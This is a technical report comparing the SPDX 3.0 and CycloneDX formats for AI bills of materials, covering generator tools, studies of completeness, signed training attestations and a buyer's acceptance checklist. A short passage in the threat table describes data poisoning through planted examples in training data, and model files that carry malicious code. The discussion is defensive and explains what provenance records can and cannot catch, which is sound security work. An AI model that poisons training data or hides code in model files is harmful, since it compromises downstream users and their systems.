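The first two results are weaker than they look because several SPDX fields accept free text, which can hold almost any fact. Rajbahadur and colleagues acknowledge that the good match they found with medical device rules depends partly on such fields, which may limit automation. The interviews are better evidence of demand because the participants did not see the proposed fields beforehand, but the researchers recruited all ten through their own professional networks.

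In the company trial, which came closest to real use, web scraping and online services could fill in only 40% of the fields for third-party models.

The 2021 edition of the international standard for SPDX, ISO/IEC 5962, describes version 2.2.1, which does not include the AI and Dataset profiles. ISO's 2026 draft would replace that edition with SPDX 3.0. A buyer who wants the profiles should ask for SPDX 3.0 by name, because a supplier could meet a clause that cites only ISO/IEC 5962:2021 without providing the profiles.

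### The same facts side by side

Both formats can record every fact in Northgate's list, but they differ in how much structure they give each one.

| Fact | CycloneDX 1.7 | SPDX 3.0 |
|---|---|---|
| Lineage of a model or dataset | `pedigree.ancestors` | `descendantOf` relationship |
| Data used for training and testing | One `datasets` list for both | Separate `trainedOn` and `testedOn` relationships |
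| Dataset sensitivity | `classification` and `sensitiveData`, both free text | `confidentialityLevel` with four levels; `hasSensitivePersonalInformation` with yes, no or no assertion |
| Energy use | Nine activities, with energy source, emissions and offsets | Training, fine-tuning and inference (running the model) only |
| Safety risk | No dedicated field; free text in `considerations` | `safetyRiskAssessment` with four levels |
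| Fairness | Group at risk, benefits, harms and mitigation | Free text in `knownBias` or `limitation` |
| Autonomy | No dedicated field | `autonomyType` with yes, no or no assertion |

The difference in how the two formats treat training and test data has the most serious consequences. If someone discovered illegal material in HelpdeskQA, Northgate's SPDX file would show that the company had used that dataset only for testing. The CycloneDX file lists HelpdeskQA and the support tickets together, so a customer would have to ask whether the model had been trained on the material. Northgate can record the distinction in a description or the formulation section, but other firms' software may not read those fields.

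Converting the SPDX file to CycloneDX would merge the two kinds of data. A converter from CycloneDX to SPDX would have to guess which relationship to use, and a wrong guess could make a contaminated model appear clean. SPDX also has no obvious place for carbon emissions or the energy used to collect and prepare data.

SPDX has an extension that can carry CycloneDX's name-and-value properties. This preserves the text, but only software written to interpret those names can use it. A firm that has to supply both formats should generate both from its own records instead of converting one into the other.

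Even SPDX's fixed scales need care. The four confidentiality levels (red, amber, green and clear) come from the Traffic Light Protocol, which sets how widely people may share information. They do not show whether the data is personal, so SPDX has a separate field for that. The safety levels come from an EU method for assessing product risk, and a "high" rating does not mean the system is "high-risk" under the AI Act.

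### Choosing between them

CycloneDX is easier to start with. A component needs only a type and a name, so Northgate can record Meadow-8B in a few lines. SPDX requires a separate package for the base model, with all the mandatory fields and both licence relationships. CycloneDX also has wider tool support. OWASP counted over 220 compatible tools in April 2024 and more than 300 in 2026 (*CycloneDX v2.0 coming soon*). Those totals cover the whole format, so they may include tools that read ordinary SBOMs but ignore the model card.

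SPDX is the better choice when the main questions are about data and rights. Rajbahadur and colleagues report that organisations often prefer SPDX for licence compliance, provenance and governance, and CycloneDX for managing vulnerabilities and automating security checks. The AI fields follow a similar pattern, as SPDX describes data relationships precisely and requires licence entries.

Tool support is the main risk with SPDX. Rajbahadur and colleagues call the new profiles fully compatible with existing SPDX tools, but the introduction to ISO's draft describes a "dramatic change" from version 2.3 to 3.0 and says that toolmakers needed time to revise their products. Before choosing SPDX, Northgate should ask the customer whether its software reads SPDX 3.0, including the AI profile. If the software reads only CycloneDX, Northgate should use CycloneDX.

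New versions of both formats are coming, but neither appears to be final as of early December 2026. OWASP planned to release CycloneDX 2.0 in the autumn and expected Ecma to approve it in December. Version 2.0 will let a supplier record what an AI agent may do, which tools it may call, where a human must approve its actions, and what it actually does. Existing CycloneDX files will continue to work.

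SPDX (2026) announced the first release candidate of SPDX 3.1 in January. In *What's new in SPDX 3.1*, Bennet (2026) reports that it updates the AI and Dataset profiles and raises the number of relationship types from 59 to 76, and that a second candidate will follow. Northgate has no reason to wait for SPDX 3.1, but it should keep its source records so that it can generate a newer version later.

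### A valid file can be almost empty

Software can check a file against a schema, a formal description of which fields the format allows and requires. At the top level, the schemas for CycloneDX 1.5 and 1.6 require only the name of the format and the version of the specification. This is therefore a valid file:

```json
{
  "bomFormat": "CycloneDX",
  "specVersion": "1.6"
}
```

The file contains no model, dataset or software. If Northgate sent it to the customer, it would pass an automated check for "a valid CycloneDX file". The format is loose partly by design, because people use it for many kinds of inventory, including some with no AI. Ecma International's *CycloneDX Bill of materials specification* (2025) notes that the standard defines no way to enforce accuracy or completeness.

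SPDX requires more, but most of it is not about AI. The five mandatory fields that the AI profile adds are all ordinary package fields, such as supplier and version. The 15 fields specific to AI are all optional. Of the 13 fields specific to datasets, only the dataset type is mandatory, and an author can set it to "no assertion". An author can also answer "no assertion" for both licences. Northgate could therefore meet every condition of the AI profile without mentioning Meadow-8B or the support tickets.

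A schema check accepts values that make no sense if they have the right form. Two examples in OWASP's guide would pass. One gives a model a test score of 58.2 with a confidence interval of 94.28 to 95.72, which does not contain the score. The other, for a made-up model, lists 31.22 tonnes of carbon dioxide for 0.4 kWh of electricity from natural gas, which would emit roughly 0.2 kg.

The SPDX AI Working Group's minimal example, by contrast, has plausible values for a small text classifier but omits the supplier and the release time, both of which ISO's draft makes mandatory. Anyone who starts from a published example should check it against the specification before filling it in.

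A customer who wants an informative file has to specify its contents as well as its format. For the chatbot, that means the base model, the data used at each stage, a hash of the weights and an explanation for every gap, none of which is mandatory in either format.

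## Filling in the record and checking what it reveals

Northgate trained its chatbot's model itself, so it can look up most of the facts its customer wants. A firm that downloads a model from a public hub has only what the publisher posted there. Some AIBOM tools help such a firm by copying the publisher's statements into the right fields after training. Several research systems instead record the facts while the software runs and sign the result. Signed records are harder to fake, but these systems work for far fewer models.

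### Copying the record from a model hub

The OWASP AIBOM Generator is a free tool for models on Hugging Face. Given a model's name, it reads the repository's metadata, model card and configuration files and writes a CycloneDX 1.6 file. According to hsiangjenli's *Introduction to SBOM, AIBOM and Their Tools* (2025), a blog post about an earlier version, the tool also searches the card's prose for set patterns, infers some values from the type of model, and inserts fallback values to keep the file valid. It then scores the record's completeness from 0 to 100, which OWASP presents as a measure of how well the publisher documented the model.

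*ALOHA* (D'Avino, Nocera and colleagues, 2025) describes a similar tool of the same name. The tool downloads a model's metadata and card, sorts the card's sections into CycloneDX fields, and adds a separate component for each dataset listed in the metadata. Inconsistent headings complicated this sorting. Among the 10,000 most downloaded models, 699 cards used the heading "Uses" from Hugging Face's template, while 1,189 used "Usage". The team therefore matched every heading that occurred more than 20 times to a section of the template.

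In a test on a random sample of 312 models, each with at least 100 downloads and 100 likes, ALOHA filled 61% of the fields. The team then read the model cards to find out why the other fields were empty. In 78% of cases the information was not in the card, and in 22% it was under a heading the tool did not recognize. Access restrictions explained 1%.

Neither tool can verify whether a publisher's statements are true. ALOHA records a base model only if the publisher declared one, and puts it in the general `properties` list instead of `pedigree`, so software that traces lineage through `pedigree` would miss the base model.

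*AIGen* (Pepe, D'Amici and Bifolco, 2026) presents a generator that connects to the developer's own training tools and writes its output in SPDX 3.0. This suits a firm like Northgate, whose training records never reach a public hub, but the customer would still have to trust those records.

### What 97,940 generated records contain

Erfan and colleagues ran the OWASP generator on Hugging Face models with more than 100 downloads and analysed the resulting 97,940 AIBOMs. The mean completeness score was 54.31, and no record scored above 68.7. Every record had a name, version and purl, but only 73.14% had a licence and 39.35% named a dataset. Technical limitations appeared in 16.74% and a safety-risk assessment in 9.76%. Almost every record had text in the description field, but only 211 (0.22%) had a meaningful description rather than a placeholder.

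The generator awards points in five categories, so the category averages give a check on the mean score:

| Category | Points available | Average share earned | Average points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Required format fields | 20 | 100% | 20.00 |
| Metadata | 20 | 40% | 8.00 |
| Basic identification | 20 | 81.75% | 16.35 |
| Model card | 30 | 19.51% | 5.85 |
| External links | 10 | 68.02% | 6.80 |
| Total | 100 | | 57.00 |

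The reported mean is about 5% below this total. The generator takes 5% off the score of any record that lacks five or more fields it classifies as important, which would reduce 57.0 to 54.15. Nearly all the records therefore probably incurred the penalty.

The first 20 points are for fields that the generator fills in itself, such as the format name and specification version, so they don't depend on the publisher's documentation. The fields that Erfan and colleagues list include neither a hash of the weights nor a base model. A record could apparently score well without the two facts a firm most needs to identify a model and trace the models it derives from.

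Most of the 269 records with the top score were for models from well-known families such as Llama, Gemma and Qwen. Many were for compressed copies that other people had republished, so a high score does not mean that the record came from the original developer.

Models that were documented well in one area tended to be documented well in others. The documentation stated technical limitations for 49% of models with both a linked research paper and a declared dataset, compared with 7% of models with neither.

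### Missing from the card or missed by the tool

Eleven fields, including intended use, ethical considerations and test metrics, were empty in every record. Erfan and colleagues advise publishers to write fuller model cards, but acknowledge that the generator's extraction method may affect which fields appear. There is good reason to think it affected these records.

Ten of the eleven empty fields have SPDX names, such as `autonomyType` and `informationAboutTraining`, although the generator writes CycloneDX. CycloneDX has its own fields for some of the same facts, including `useCases` for intended use and `performanceMetrics` for test results. The blog post by hsiangjenli reproduces the scoring rule for one of the ten, `modelExplainability`. The scorer checks the file's metadata for a property with exactly that name, so if the generator never writes it, the field counts as missing regardless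 of what the model card contains.

The table below gives ALOHA's results for comparison. Its last column adds the fields ALOHA filled to those the researchers found elsewhere in the card.

| Field | OWASP generator, 97,940 models | ALOHA, 312 models | In the card at all, same 312 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Licence | 73% | 91% | 94% |
| Datasets | 39% | 28% | 38% |
| Description | 0.2% meaningful | 43% | 82% |
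| Intended use | 0% | 25% | 35% |
| Test results | 0% | 13% | 46% |

ALOHA sampled more popular models, which may have better cards, but that can't explain the zeros. If a quarter of the 1,643 models in the pool it sampled from stated an intended use, that would be about 400 models, and most of those should have had enough downloads to be in the larger study too.

The low figure for descriptions probably has a similar cause. The instructions for OWASP's *AIBOM Generator* list summarising the card into a description as an optional setting. Erfan and colleagues say they gave the tool a model name and an output path, but they don't mention turning that setting on.

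The finding about datasets holds up much better. When D'Avino and colleagues read the cards themselves, they found no dataset information in 62% of them. Better extraction would recover many descriptions and statements of intended use, but publishers have to supply most of the missing dataset names, and they may not be eager to help. *Are AIBOMs Welcome?*, by Nocera, Romano and colleagues, reports limited engagement from the Hugging Face community and mixed views of AIBOMs. The tool is still changing, and OWASP's *Evolving AI Transparency* (2025) lists field checks, scoring and extraction among the things the project is improving.

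### Recording the facts as they happen

The alternative is an attestation, a signed statement that a given step, such as a training run, used given inputs and produced given outputs. Vandendriessche, Thijsman and colleagues (2026), in *AIBoMGen*, built a training platform that produces one for every job:

1. The developer uploads a dataset, a starting model and the training settings.
2. The platform trains the model with its own fixed code in an isolated environment, and records the settings and software.
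3. It hashes the inputs and outputs and lists the hashes in a signed attestation.
4. It writes a CycloneDX AIBOM that refers to the attestation, and signs that too.

A recipient can then ask the platform to check the signatures, or upload a file to see whether its hash matches the record. The guarantee holds only if developers cannot run their own code on the platform, since that code could falsify the record.

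In tests on a single PC, producing the AIBOM took less than 0.4 seconds whether training lasted 13 seconds or almost four minutes. These were very small jobs, and hashing takes longer as files grow, so the tests are little guide to how long it would take for a large language model. The platform also supports only classification and regression (predicting categories and numbers) in the TensorFlow toolkit, so Northgate could not have trained its chatbot there. Other systems rely on processors with a protected area that can verify the code running inside it. Vandendriessche and colleagues object that this ties developers to particular hardware, though they may add support for such processors later to allow more kinds of training.

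*TAIBOM* (Safronov, McCaigue and colleagues, 2025) proposes a design that does not depend on a single platform. Every dataset, piece of code, configuration and set of weights gets its own signed hash, so separate organisations can vouch for separate steps. Links connect the finished system back to the training data. The team published a toolkit but no measurements. They evaluated the design by comparing it on paper with model cards, CycloneDX and SPDX in four uses.

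SPDX 3.0 can distinguish training data from test data with `trainedOn` and `testedOn`, so the comparison is too harsh in faulting SPDX for lacking this ability. A fairer criticism is that a valid file in either format can link a model to a dataset without proof that the link is real.

Very large datasets are a problem for any system of this kind. Safronov and colleagues suggest hashing only a sample of the data, which saves time but can miss small changes. If a developer hashes a random 1% of a dataset's blocks, someone who alters ten blocks has about a 90% chance of going undetected.

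*Operationalising Artificial Intelligence Bills of Materials (AIBOMs) for Verifiable AI Provenance* (Radanliev, Santos and colleagues, 2026) describes a system that records how models are used more than how they are trained. It is for trusted research environments, secure facilities where researchers analyse sensitive data such as health records. The system lists the installed software before a job, tracks what the job loads while it runs, and hashes the results afterwards. It also checks the software against databases of known flaws and signs the finished record.

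The team reports that it could rebuild software environments from the records with 98.7% fidelity. The system found 91.4% of the known flaws present, and 96.2% of the flaws it reported were correct matches. Average review time fell from 110 to 41 minutes. These results mostly concern ordinary software, and the records still identify training data only by a name that someone enters.

The paper's example record also has a basic error. It gives the model's type as `ai-model`, which CycloneDX does not allow. The paper's validation script would not catch this because it accepts any text in that field. A buyer should therefore check a CycloneDX file against the official schema as well as running any test the supplier provides.

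### Five situations a buyer may face

| Situation | What a well-filled AIBOM shows | What else the buyer needs |
|---|---|---|
| Someone swaps the model file after release | The hash of the original file | A trusted signature on the AIBOM |
| The training data was poisoned | Which datasets the developer used | Screening of the data and tests of the model |
| The model file contains malicious code | Which file it is | A scan, or a format that cannot hold code |
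| The developer hides the base model | Nothing, unless a signed training record covers the starting weights | A comparison with known models |
| A publisher recalls a dataset | Which models list the dataset | Answers from suppliers who left the data unknown |

A file hash in the AIBOM can reveal a swapped file only if the attacker cannot change the AIBOM as well. Someone who can replace a file on a download page may also be able to replace an unsigned record beside it. A signature prevents this as long as the signing key stays secret. ALOHA's published example has no file hash, so it could not reveal a swap.

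**Poisoned data.** An attacker can poison a dataset by adding examples that teach the model to misbehave. Safronov and colleagues list poisoning among the problems their design addresses, but a hash only exposes changes made after hashing. If an attacker had planted messages in Northgate's support tickets before the company hashed them, every later hash check would pass. Vandendriessche and colleagues acknowledge the same gap in their platform. The AIBOM helps once someone finds the poisoned data, because it shows which models used the dataset.

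**Malicious code.** Some model formats can store code that runs when a user opens the file. A signature would only confirm that the infected file is the one the supplier sent. AIBoMGen opens uploaded models in a restricted mode inside an isolated environment, but its designers concede that this may not stop everything. They suggest formats such as Safetensors, which is designed to prevent code from running.

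**A hidden base model.** If Northgate had passed off Meadow-8B as its own work, a generator would have copied the claim. A configuration file might hint at the base model. ALOHA's example records a model's architecture family as "llama", but a developer can train a new model from scratch using the Llama design. A platform like AIBoMGen would hash the starting weights, and the customer could compare that hash with the published Meadow-8B file's. Northgate could defeat this check by changing a single weight before uploading the model. The customer would then need an expert to compare the two sets of weights.

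An AIBOM is most useful when a dataset is recalled, as the search for LAION-5B showed. But 59,398 of the generated Hugging Face records name no dataset, so a search could not rule out any of those models. Signed records don't yet solve the problem either. AIBoMGen cannot automatically link the records of successive models, and Safronov and colleagues leave the procedure for withdrawing trust from a compromised dataset to future work.

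### Secret data and changing systems

Better tools cannot extract facts that a developer refuses to disclose, but Radanliev and colleagues argue that an AIBOM need not contain the data itself. A developer can record an identifier, a version, a hash and the conditions of access, and an auditor with permission to see the data can later confirm that it matches the record.

This works well for Northgate's support tickets, whose contents are private but whose existence is not. It works less well when the developer wants to keep its choice of data secret. If the developer trained on an unmodified public dataset, anyone could hash that dataset and find the match. If the developer filtered the data first, the hash would not match any public dataset, and a customer could not use it to search for a recalled one.

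A neutral party could see the data and sign a statement about it without publishing the data. Vandendriessche and colleagues suggest that a government consumer protection agency could back a platform like theirs. The developer would have to trust that agency with its data. The contract clause proposed by Friedman and Leiserson avoids this, but it requires the buyer to trust the supplier.

An AIBOM can also go out of date after delivery. Suppose Northgate's chatbot looks up parcels through another company's online service. If that company changes the service, the AIBOM is out of date even though Northgate has changed nothing. An AI agent that chooses its own tools or retrieves web pages may use different components on every run. Trail of Bits' *Our response to the US Army’s RFI on developing AIBOM tools* (2024) warned that a static record cannot capture some aspects of a model's training and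 use, and that buyers would also need other security audits.

Radanliev and colleagues record each run, including the settings and sources of randomness, and mark components they cannot verify. Such a record can help explain what went wrong in a past run, but a buyer cannot use it to predict what the agent will use in future runs. For that, the buyer needs limits on which tools and data sources the agent may use, and a way to enforce them. The AIBOM can list the permitted tools, while run-time logs show which ones the agent used.

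### An acceptance check for the buyer

Northgate's customer could check the AIBOM in this order:

1. Validate the file against the official schema for its format and version.
2. Verify the signature and find out whose key made it. Northgate's own signature shows that Northgate issued the record, not that the contents are true.
3. Compute the hash of each delivered model file and compare it with the record. If the model runs on someone else's servers, note that this check is impossible.
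4. Follow the lineage back to the first model, and look for the training data at every stage. Each gap should have an explanation.
5. Ask where each important fact came from: a model card, a training log or a signed attestation.
6. Search for a dataset that should be there, such as HelpdeskQA, to confirm that the customer's own software can find it.
7. Scan the model files for malicious code and test the model's behaviour separately.
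8. Agree which changes require a new AIBOM, including changes to outside services and tools.

A failed signature or a hash that doesn't match is a reason to reject the delivery until Northgate explains it. An unexplained gap is a reason to send the record back, but if the gap is explained, as with Meadow Labs' refusal to name its training data, the customer must decide whether it can accept the risk. A completeness score should not settle any of these decisions.
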